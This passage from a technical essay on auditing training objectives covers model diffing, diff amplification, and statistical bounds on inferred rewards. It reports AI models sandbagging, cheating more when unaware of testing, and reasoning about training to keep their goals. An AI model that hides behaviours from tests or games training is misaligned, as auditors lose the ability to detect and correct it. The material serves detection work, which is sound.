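
Researchers tried this in 2026 on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top hundred continuations included some that revealed the planted behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent that could read the top-ranked continuations had an average detection rate of 0.73 and scored nearly perfectly on the models trained on documents.

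Models from unrelated families worked nearly as well as the earlier version when used as the reference model, probably because the planted behaviours were so odd that almost any other model would give them a low probability. This is useful when a developer withholds the earlier version. However, comparing against an unrelated model can show only that a behaviour is unusual, not that fine-tuning caused it, since the earlier version may have behaved the same way. The auditor still needs the earlier version to calculate a log-ratio and draw conclusions about the reward.

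The method also failed to expose models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. In one case it found only a fondness for double negatives, which the researchers had added as a distractor. Sandbagging may be hard to find this way because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an ordinary one. Human auditors have struggled too, classifying only one of five models correctly in an earlier exercise that *Diff Mining* describes. Another model was trained to assume that its user is female, but none of its top hundred continuations clearly showed this, perhaps because few continuations of random text mention the user.

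The auditor can also generate text with the earlier model and look for continuations that are improbable under the later one. When researchers did this with the AuditBench model that favours Russia, several of the continuations mentioned the United States. This could help reveal behaviours that training suppressed, which an auditor who samples only the later model may never see.

Another way to find rare behaviour is to exaggerate the change while the model writes. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, the next token comes from the adjusted logits

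amplified logits = later logits + α (later logits − earlier logits),

where α is greater than zero. This multiplies the log-ratio gap between any two possible next tokens by 1 + α. If A, B and C in the three-response example were single tokens, an α of 1 would raise the probability of C from 60 to 90 percent, the same effect as halving β.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at an α of 0.3, it did so about once in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones.

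Amplification can also give early warning during training. After 5 percent of a reinforcement-learning run, an Olmo model still refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100. Goodfire stresses that amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour is. An auditor who finds a behaviour this way has to measure its rate in the ordinary model before using it in any bound.

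### Taking the weight change apart

With access to both sets of weights, an auditor can subtract one from the other. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, then simplifies the difference. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix of weight changes as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each part stretches its input along one direction and the numbers σ run from largest to smallest. The method keeps only the largest part of each matrix, adds it to the earlier model and asks the resulting hybrid about its quirks.

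The hope is that the largest part contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training to hide it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* calls this speculative and reports that the method succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of attempts with AuditBench models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent with those trained on transcripts. One likely reason is that the hybrid has to describe its own behaviour. Before the training against confessions, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the transcript-trained ones only 10.5 percent.

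AuditBench also suits the method because each model has only one planted behaviour. On the model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one part of each matrix revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three beliefs. The agent could make only ten guesses, so it could have found at most ten.

The conference paper's other method, adversarial decoding, doesn't require access to model weights. It amplifies the difference between the later model's logits and a reference model's to bring out tokens that fine-tuning had made too unlikely for ordinary sampling to select. Its results matched those of weight truncation. It also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the earlier model.

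In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own changes. They created 4,760 small weight changes, each making a model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They used all but 100 of these to train an add-on that answers "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100, its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions. But an add-on trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to expect before training an add-on.

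### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

These success rates come mostly from models trained narrowly, on many examples of a single behaviour. Such models show the behaviour, or traces of it, in unrelated contexts. In some models with a secret trigger, perplexity differencing recovered the exact hidden sentence without the trigger. A competent deceptive model would be unlikely to reveal its objective while continuing random web text, so a high success rate on these models may create false confidence.

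*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* investigated why these traces appear. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can predict the examples better if it is always biased towards cakes. The researchers removed this constant bias from three models by replacing that component of their activations with the corresponding component from the model before fine-tuning. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the bias was a form of overfitting.

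Diluting the training data weakens the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially reduced the traces, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In one model, even the smallest dilution weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil, so its traces faded partly because the behaviour itself was weaker, not just better hidden.

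*Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary documents for every fine-tuning document, and the agents that used its results also scored higher. It can detect small changes in improbable tokens, while the activation method depends on a strong average signal. This comparison covered only models trained on false baking facts, so it provides limited evidence about commercial releases.

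Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace in the activations. The researchers also compared narrowly trained models with versions from before their chat training, so the difference included both stages. The agent still identified the narrow topic about as well. An auditor who uses this method on a model trained in several stages may therefore see only the narrow, recent one.

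Some evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Perplexity differencing showed that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had acquired a tendency to frame answers around Chinese law and politics, which didn't appear in other Qwen models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) starts from a suspected behaviour instead of searching for one. Its method briefly trains 3 to 25 percent of a model's parameters on that behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. Training too many parameters makes models with and without the behaviour look alike. The method worked on one public model's apparent distress in long conversations and on another's false claims to have run code.

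### From a topic to a reward

Naming the topic of a fine-tuning run is much easier than identifying what it rewarded. For the models trained on false baking facts, the activation-difference study gave 2 out of 5 for identifying the subject and higher grades only for specific facts, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. The agent that scored at least 2 on 91 percent of the 33 models scored at least 4 on only 30 percent.

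Words about a topic can become more likely whether training encouraged or discouraged something related to it, so the topic alone does not show which happened. In the model with 52 false beliefs, the name of the programming language Kotlin became more likely because of a belief that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code, while "chocolate" became more likely because of a belief about a preference. In another model, trained never to say the word "smile", *Diff Mining* found that "selfies" and "photos" became more likely.

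The auditor can use the topic to decide what to measure next. If the topic is chocolate, the auditor could write two beef stew recipes that differ only in whether they include chocolate. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.8 higher for the recipe with chocolate, and imperfect training may have shifted each log-ratio by up to 0.3. The reward gap is then between 0.2β and 1.4β, so chocolate increased the reward, if the developer trained with a reward at all.

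Descriptions of behaviour make better starting points than single words. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing the two versions' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The differences the language model described were typically more abstract, which makes them easier to turn into weighted features.

A search can also find real differences and still fail the benchmark. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents found real differences between a model organism and its original, but not the secret behaviour that training was supposed to instil. The paper attributes this failure to the model organism. The same problem arises with real releases, because an accurate account of how behaviour changed may not match what the developer intended to reward.

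### How much the untested part could matter

However good the search, some uses will remain untested. An auditor can still bound the overall change in a behaviour, in the same way that Manski bounded a population share with some answers missing. If the tests cover a share q of use,

overall change = q × (change where tested) + (1 − q) × (change elsewhere).

Suppose the tests cover 90 percent of use, and the rate of flattery there rose by 5 percentage points. This contributes 4.5 points to the overall change. In the other 10 percent, the model could have gone from always flattering to never flattering, or the reverse, which contributes anything from −10 to 10 points. The overall change therefore lies between −5.5 and 14.5 points. This interval is twice as wide as the untested share because the rate there could have risen or fallen.

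| Assumption about the untested 10 percent of use | Overall change, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −5.5 to 14.5 |
| Training never lowered the rate of flattery | 4.5 to 14.5 |
| The earlier model flattered 3 percent of the time there | 4.2 to 14.2 |
| The change there was within 10 points of the measured change | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| The change there was the same | 5.0 |

The auditor might be able to check the assumption in the third row, because the developer may have records of how people used the earlier model. The assumption rules out a large fall, since a rate of 3 percent can't fall by more than 3 points.

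The conclusion that flattery rose overall has a high breakdown point, since it fails only if flattery fell by 45 points or more in the untested uses. Without any assumption about those uses, we could reach the same conclusion only if the tests covered more than 95.2 percent of use.

To cover 90 percent of use, the auditor has to divide real use into categories and draw test prompts at random from categories that make up 90 percent of it. A list of prompts that someone made up has no known coverage, however long it is. Prompts found by searching for differences would exaggerate the change, because the auditor kept only those that the two versions answered differently. The auditor can use the search to decide which behaviour to measure, but has to estimate its rate from prompts chosen without looking at the answers.

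An overall rate can also hide the most serious cases. If tests cover 99.9 percent of use, the untested part can change the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. That hardly matters for flattery, but a model that sabotages code for one customer could do so in all of that 0.1 percent, or 1,000 conversations in every million. For harms like this, the auditor should report the range of possible rates within the untested uses, which is 0 to 100 percent without further assumptions.

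The same gap affects conclusions about the objective, because the data don't limit how much weight the objective gives a feature that varies only in the untested uses. Rewards that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on other prompts, just as rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ in a new one.

### When a model behaves differently under test

The coverage bounds assume that a model answers a test prompt as it would answer the same prompt in real use. If the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the 5-point rise applies only to its behaviour in tests. In the worst case, the auditor has learned nothing about real use, and the overall change could be anything from −100 to 100 points.

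Assuming a limit on how often this happens narrows the range. Suppose the earlier model never adjusts its behaviour, the later one hides its flattery on at most 5 percent of test prompts, and training never lowered the rate in the untested uses. The true rise is then between 5 and 10 points in the tested categories, and between 4.5 and 19 points overall. The 5 percent limit has to come from outside the test results, because the answers are the same whether the behaviour is hidden or absent.

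Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the effect can be much larger than 5 percent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Change, in points |
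|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | −23 |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | −46 |

Adding one sentence that announced the test doubled the apparent reduction in cheating from one version to the next. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even without the sentence, the model could have recognised the task as a test, so those runs may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

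Other models also show signs of recognising tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. A model's reasoning does not always show whether it has recognised a test. OpenAI has described reasoning late in reinforcement learning that was so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated or trained.

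A model that reasons about its training also makes the objective harder to infer. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model sometimes reasons about how its present actions will affect future models. They had not tried to elicit this, and the tasks did not mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

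If a model did this, its behaviour could change on prompts that resemble training and stay the same elsewhere. An auditor who tested only prompts unlike those in training would see log-ratios near zero and might conclude that training had rewarded nothing relevant. If the auditor tested only prompts like those in training, they could recover the reward correctly but still make poor predictions about the model's behaviour in use.

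The auditor can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. One way is to replay real conversations, with users' permission, and compare the probabilities the two versions assign to the next reply. The auditor can also repeat part of the audit with and without signs of testing, as in the Fable experiment. A large gap shows that the test results can't be relied on to represent real use, but a small gap may only mean that the model recognised both conditions. Højmark and Newman argue for examining models throughout training, not just at the final checkpoint. Their best guess is that this kind of reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and the responses sampled during training could show when it began.

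## Sampling error and the difference between a set and a posterior

Even when a model behaves the same in tests as in use, an auditor sees only a finite number of its responses. Most of the bounds so far treated averages and log-ratios as exact, although in practice an auditor has to estimate them. Collecting more samples reduces this sampling error but does not shrink the identified set. An auditor can keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate by putting a confidence region around the set, or combine them in a single probability distribution over objectives. The combined distribution is easier to use, but it can make an objective look better determined than it is.

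### Confidence regions for a set and for a value

In the earlier illustration, comparisons with the earlier model and a rejected candidate put the weight on warmth between 0.20 and 0.43. Suppose both limits are estimates with a standard error of 0.03, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value unlimited data would give. A 95 percent confidence region comes from a procedure that would cover its target in 95 percent of repeated audits. The target can be the whole identified set or only the true weight, a single value inside that set.

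A region that covers the whole set must extend past both ends. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end means moving each limit outwards by 1.96 standard errors, which gives a region from 0.14 to 0.49.

Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that a region can be narrower if it only has to cover the true weight, not the whole set. If the true weight is 0.20, the region misses it only when the estimated lower limit is much too high, because the upper limit is too far away to fall below 0.20. Each end can therefore have the full 5 percent chance of error, so the region extends only 1.645 standard errors beyond each estimated limit, from 0.15 to 0.48.

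| Standard error | Samples needed | Region for the whole set | Region for the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | The original number | 0.141 to 0.489 | 0.151 to 0.479 |
| 0.015 | 4 times as many | 0.171 to 0.459 | 0.175 to 0.455 |
| 0.003 | 100 times as many | 0.194 to 0.436 | 0.195 to 0.435 |

Both regions close in on the interval from 0.20 to 0.43 and never get any shorter than that.

The figure of 1.645 is too small when the set is short, because a value near one end is then also near the other. For an interval of known length, Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive the right number of standard errors, c, from

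Φ(length/standard error + c) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The interval in the example is almost eight standard errors long, so c is 1.645. If it were one standard error long, c would be 1.68. If its length were zero, c would be 1.96, the usual figure for a point-identified quantity.

A region for the true weight is enough to support a claim about what training rewarded. Moon and Schorfheide find the literature unclear about when to prefer a region for the whole set, but they loosely argue that it may suit readers who want to prepare for the worst value in the set.

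Sampling error also reduces the tolerance for imperfect training. With exact limits, the conclusion that accuracy had the larger weight held for a slack of up to 0.025. If the upper limit must stay below 0.50 after adding 1.645 standard errors, the conclusion holds only for a slack of up to about 0.008.

In 2007, Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer proposed a general method for building a confidence region, which can be used when an objective has many weights and the identified set has no simple endpoints to adjust. The auditor defines a score that is zero when an objective satisfies every equation and inequality, and grows with the size of the violations. The confidence region contains every objective whose score, computed from the sample, is below a cutoff. The auditor chooses the cutoff so that the region covers the whole identified set with the desired probability.

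Limits that combine several comparisons need a further correction. Suppose ten rejected candidates all imply the same upper limit of 0.43, each with an independent error of 0.03. The auditor would naturally use the lowest of the ten estimates, which averages about 0.38 because choosing the lowest favours estimates that chance pushed down. Econometricians correct for this by raising the limit until it is at least as likely to be too high as too low.

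### When no objective fits

An estimated set can also be empty. In the same illustration, a second rejected candidate implied a weight of at most 0.09, while the comparison with the earlier model required at least 0.20. If each limit has an independent standard error of 0.03, the gap of 0.11 is 2.6 times its own standard error. If some weight satisfied both true limits, a gap that large would appear in at most about one audit in 200, so the auditor should conclude that an assumption is wrong, such as zero slack or the list of features. But a gap of 0.03 could appear by chance in almost a quarter of audits. Both comparisons use the later model's averages, so in practice their errors are related, and the auditor should estimate the standard error of the gap directly.

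When assumptions imply exact equations, sampling error can leave the set of compatible objectives empty even if the assumptions are true. For example, two training runs that differ only in their KL penalties should have proportional log-ratios, but estimates from samples will almost never be exactly proportional. The usual remedy is to keep every objective that fits within a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows.

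A very short set is also suspect, because slightly wrong assumptions can make a set very short. If the limits are 0.30 and 0.31, the audit may have measured the weight almost exactly, or the assumptions may be wrong by slightly less than it would take to leave the set empty.

Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, turn this check into a probability. They start with a posterior distribution for the probabilities of people's choices, which describes how plausible each possible value is after seeing the data. They then draw from it many times and calculate the identified set for each draw. The share of draws with an empty set is the posterior probability that no parameters fit. Tamer and Walker prove that, given enough data, one can tell from this probability whether the assumptions contradict the truth. In the warmth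 example, with no prior information about the two limits, the probability that no parameters fit would be about 99.5 percent for the gap of 0.11 and 76 percent for the gap of 0.03.

Finding a set that isn't empty is much weaker evidence, because an unrestricted reward can fit any pair of versions.

### A posterior inside the identified set

Tamer and Walker calculate a posterior for the set as a whole. The more common Bayesian approach is to calculate one for the unknown weight itself. It starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the auditor believes before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' rule. When the weight is point-identified, the posterior concentrates around the true value as data accumulate, and its 95 percent interval, called a credible interval, comes to match the confidence interval.

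Neither happens when the data identify only a set. The prior then has two parts. One describes beliefs about quantities the data can reveal, such as the two limits on warmth's weight. The other, the conditional prior, describes beliefs about where the weight lies between those limits. All the weights between them predict the same data, so Bayes' rule leaves the conditional prior unchanged. Moon and Schorfheide trace this observation to Joseph Kadane's 1974 work.

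If the auditor considers all weights between the limits equally likely, the posterior with unlimited data is uniform from 0.20 to 0.43. Its middle 95 percent runs from 0.206 to 0.424, which is inside the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) prove more generally that, in large samples, the shortest credible sets leave out part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond it. At a standard error of 0.03, the credible interval in the example runs from about 0.18 to 0.45, which is wider than the identified set but shorter than both confidence regions.

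If the true weight is 0.20, the credible interval from an audit with unlimited data will miss it every time. The interval's 95 percent coverage is an average over the prior, so it still holds despite these misses. But the auditor wants to know about one particular release, and the developer did not draw its objective at random from the auditor's prior.

The auditor also has no neutral prior to use. The probability that warmth had more than a third of the total weight is 42 percent if the auditor assumes that all values of warmth's weight are equally likely, 50 percent if the auditor assumes this of the ratio of warmth's weight to accuracy's, and 25 percent if the auditor assumes it of the inverse ratio. More data would not make these probabilities converge.

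### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian inference to recover a reward from a language model's outputs before and after training. They argue that earlier methods return a single, overconfident estimate of the reward even though many rewards explain the same behaviour, and that a posterior would show this ambiguity.

They trained the later models themselves, so they knew the true reward. Their seven starting models, from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The models continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 pieces of text. They used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to reward continuations that a separate classifier rated as less toxic. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, between 12 and 26 percent of the smaller models' continuations were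 toxic before training, and for most of these models the figure fell to 2 percent or less.

The inference then works as follows:

1. For each prompt, sample a continuation of about 20 tokens from each version.
2. Turn each continuation into a list of numerical features by averaging the model's internal representation of its tokens, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features.
3. Give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same variance.
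4. Treat the detoxified model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair, with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. This has the same form as the rule derived earlier for telling which version wrote which response.
5. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian distribution in which the weights are independent of one another.
6. Split the pairs into five equal batches and process them in turn, using the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

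Bou and colleagues track the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks. They interpret a steady fall as evidence that non-identifiability is decreasing.

They ran a second test on helpfulness, using conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a helpfulness reward model as the true reward.

| Result | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
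|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Chance of scoring a good text above a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Final log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The inferred reward therefore separated toxic from non-toxic text well, especially in the larger model, and did less well on helpfulness.

Bou and colleagues also report that the probabilities for pairs were well calibrated, but their Brier score of 0.053 is too low to match their error rate of 24.8 percent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Each pair that the model ranks wrongly has a squared difference of at least 0.25, so that error rate implies a score of at least 0.062. The two figures must come from different probabilities or different pairs, which makes the calibration hard to judge.

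Next, they tested whether the posterior could flag unreliable inputs. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs from three signals. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks an affected output above a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored between 0.55 and 0.58, the average inferred reward between 0.63 and 0.71, and the variance of the inferred reward between 0.86 and 0.88.

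The last step was to retrain the baseline model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first batch alone, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from the second batch onwards, its text stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

### What the shrinking posterior measured

The five batches came from the same two models and the same prompts, so the later batches could reduce sampling error but could not shrink the identified set. A small calculation shows that the log-determinant does not distinguish between sampling error and the size of the identified set.

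Suppose two features are identical in every response, and their weights w₁ and w₂ have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The data reveal the sum of the weights and nothing about their difference. Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent, each with a variance of 2. Let the data reduce the variance of the sum to v. Since w₁ is half the sum plus half the difference, its variance is

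(v + 2)/4,

which approaches 0.5 as v approaches zero. The determinant of the covariance matrix is v/2, which approaches zero, so its logarithm falls without limit.

| Variance of the sum, v | Log-determinant | Exact variance of each weight | Variance if the approximation treats the weights as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the prior) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | −4.6 | 0.505 | 0.020 |
| 0.0002 | −9.2 | 0.500 | 0.0002 |

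If the sum is 1.2, the exact posterior gives each weight a mean of 0.6 and a 95 percent interval from −0.79 to 1.99. The log-determinant has fallen sharply, but the auditor still can't tell whether training rewarded or penalised the first feature.

The last column shows the result of the kind of approximation Bou and colleagues used. If we hold w₂ fixed, the sum determines w₁ exactly. An approximation with independent weights can't represent w₁ rising while w₂ falls, so it gives w₁ only the tiny variance it has when w₂ is fixed. As the data accumulate, its estimate of each weight narrows to exactly 0.6. That figure comes from the prior, which treats the two weights alike.

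Features from a network's internal representations are rarely identical but often correlated, and the approximation then understates the uncertainty in the same way. An auditor could check for this by keeping the full covariance matrix and comparing the posterior variance of each combination of weights with its prior variance. In the example, the variance of w₁ − w₂ would still be 2, which shows that the data contain no information about it.

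In Bou and colleagues' model, conflicting data cannot make the posterior expand, so the log-determinant cannot also serve as the warning sign they suggest it could be. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a linear reward, every pair makes the log-likelihood more sharply curved, whichever response is preferred. The best-fitting Gaussian after each batch is therefore never wider than the one before, and the log-determinant would fall even if the preferences were assigned at random.

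They also compared five batches with a single round of inference. The log-determinant was −897 with five batches and −196 with one round, although the single round ranked slightly more pairs correctly, at 76.0 percent. They take this as evidence that sequential updating improves identifiability. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches. The difference must therefore come from the approximation or the fitting if both procedures used the same pairs, but it reflects the amount of data if the single round used fewer.

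Retraining can't settle the question either, because when two features are identical, the weight pairs (1.2, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1.2) all produce the same model.

The retraining test can still reject a bad reward, as it did after the first batch. The later rewards were better, as we would expect, since they drew on more data and so should have less sampling error. This improvement shows that an auditor can recover a usable reward from paired outputs, at least for a simple objective and prompts like those in training.

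The keyword test also counts in favor of the variance, which identified the altered prompts much better than the toxicity classifier or the average reward did. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. This is not very surprising, because when the reward is linear and the weights are independent, the variance is a weighted sum of the text's squared features, so it almost has to grow with that distance.

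An auditor can use the variance to find unfamiliar inputs, but it may miss the ones where the ambiguity matters most. Suppose warmth and agreement always appeared together in the data, and the auditor considers a warm response that disagrees with the user. With the variances in the table, the exact variance of its reward would be about 0.5, but an approximation with independent weights would put it near zero.

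Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive, and that they tested only small and medium-sized models, with a classifier in place of human judgements. They suggest richer rewards and more structured priors as next steps, but neither would help with features that always vary together.

### Using every prior at once

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, show how to use Bayesian methods without relying on a conditional prior that the data can't update. They use a single prior for the quantities the data can reveal. For everything else, they consider every conditional prior that places all its probability inside the identified set, apply Bayes' rule to each, and report the range of results.

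For warmth's weight, with estimated limits of 0.20 and 0.43 and standard errors of 0.03, the auditor would report three kinds of result:

- The posterior mean lies between 0.20 and 0.43, depending on the prior.
- The robust credible region, which has a probability of at least 95 percent under every prior in the class, is about 0.14 to 0.49. This matches the confidence region for the whole set.
- The probability that accuracy had the larger weight is at least 99 percent under every prior. The probability that warmth had more than a third of the weight could be anything from 0 to almost 100 percent.

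The auditor can draw many pairs of limits from their posterior instead of going through the priors one by one. The lowest possible probability of a statement is the share of draws in which the statement holds for every weight between the limits, and the highest is the share in which it holds for at least one weight.

Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, in large samples, the range of posterior means converges to the identified set if the set is convex, and that the robust credible region covers the set as often as a confidence region should. If the auditor applied the method to the two identical features and also assumed that neither weight is negative, the range of posterior means for each weight would be 0 to 1.2, however much data the auditor collected.

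*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) describes a simpler method for models of repeated choice. The method starts with a 95 percent credible set for the choice probabilities and keeps every parameter value consistent with at least one point in it. An auditor could do the same with the probabilities that the two versions assign to their responses. The resulting set may be wider than necessary, but in large samples it does not depend on the shape of the prior.

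Economists have found that the conditional prior can strongly affect results. Many use structural vector autoregressions (SVARs) to study how the economy responds to events such as a change in interest rates, and these models often assume only the direction of some responses. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of monetary policy and found that they could learn little from such assumptions alone, so the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have shown, in several applications, that much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the conditional prior.

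### When prior knowledge is information

The drawback of considering every prior is that it treats absurd beliefs and well-founded ones alike. Suppose an auditor has the reward code for twenty earlier releases from the same developer, and the weight on warmth was between 0.25 and 0.35 in all of them. The auditor has good reason to think that a weight of 0.30 is more likely than 0.42 in the new release, but the interval from 0.20 to 0.43 doesn't reflect this.

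Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, defends the use of such knowledge. Jiang proves that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior in large samples is the prior restricted to the identified set. This makes it easy to combine a set with other evidence. For example, if a few observations are exact and the rest give only ranges, a researcher can form a prior from the exact ones and use the ranges to narrow it. In an audit, a few disclosed reward scores could serve as the exact observations.

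The reply is convincing when the prior summarises real evidence. The Gaussian prior in the Alignment Auditor expresses only the initial belief that no feature matters more than another. A prior based on the developer's earlier releases rests on more evidence, but auditors can't tell from the audited data whether the new release departs from the earlier pattern, and they are often called in because of that suspicion.

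An auditor can also use a limited set of priors, rather than just one or all of them. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that both extremes often represent a researcher's knowledge poorly, and develop a method between them. For example, an auditor could consider only priors that put at least half their probability on weights between 0.25 and 0.35. If the weight is known to lie between 0.20 and 0.43, its posterior mean would then lie between 0.225 and 0.39.

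Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. In *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) recommend always publishing the robust results, and adding the ordinary posterior only when researchers have a credible conditional prior. Readers can then compare the two to see how much the prior contributed.

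## Turning a set of possible objectives into an audit decision

An audit that ends with a set of possible objectives still has to inform a decision, such as whether to release a model. No published standard appears to cover this step for audits of training objectives, so the rule and report format below are proposals, illustrated with invented numbers.

### A rule with three verdicts

The auditor states a claim about the training objective and checks it against every objective in the identified set. The claim passes if it holds for all of them, fails if it holds for none, and is otherwise undecided.

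An auditor might test the claim that warmth had a weight below 0.5. In the earlier illustration, comparing the later model with the earlier one put the weight between 0.20 and 1, so the claim is undecided. Adding the rejected candidate narrows the range to between 0.20 and 0.43, so the claim passes. It still passes with a slack of up to 0.025. With no slack, it also passes after allowing for sampling error, because the confidence region extends only to 0.48.

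Stronger claims fail at smaller amounts of slack, which Masten and Poirier illustrate by drawing a separate frontier for each strength of claim. The claim that warmth's weight was below 0.6 would hold with a slack of up to 0.06, but the claim that it was below 0.45 would hold only up to 0.0075. The claim that it was below 0.4 is undecided even with no slack. Someone who chose the claim after seeing the range could nearly always find one that passes, so the auditor should choose the claims beforehand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend similar pre-registration in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies.

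The auditor has to check each claim against whole objectives rather than the range of each weight separately. Suppose the weights on warmth and agreement can't be negative and must sum to 1.2. Then "training rewarded warmth" and "training rewarded agreement" are both undecided, because either weight could be zero, but "training rewarded at least one of them" passes, because they can't both be zero.

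If the set is empty, the auditor should give no verdict, because every claim would pass and fail at once.

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. The three-verdict rule applies this idea to claims. Their test of whether data suffice to answer a question requires agreement within every group of equivalent rewards. The three-verdict rule is less demanding because it requires agreement only within the group that fits the models under audit.

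Financial auditors distinguish a bad result from a lack of evidence, which is also the difference between "fails" and "undecided". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for audits of US public companies. Under its *AS 3105* (2017), an adverse opinion means that the accounts do not fairly present the company's finances, while a disclaimer means that the auditor expresses no opinion.

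### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report on a training objective could do this in five parts:

1. The measured contrast, with its sampling error and the prompts behind it.
2. The assumptions, from weakest to strongest, and the identified set under each.
3. The breakdown point of each conclusion.
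4. The verdict on each claim.
5. The further evidence most likely to change or strengthen a verdict.

In the warmth example, the list of assumptions would look like this, with each row adding one to those above it.

| Assumption | Warmth's weight | "Below 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is a weighted sum of warmth and accuracy, with no negative weights | 0 to 1 | Undecided |
| The later model scored at least as high as the earlier one | 0.20 to 1 | Undecided |
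| It also scored at least as high as the rejected candidate | 0.20 to 0.43 | Passes |

This follows Molinari's advice to report what each added assumption contributes. The pass depends entirely on the last row, so the claim is undecided for a reader who doubts that the developer rejected the candidate because of its score.

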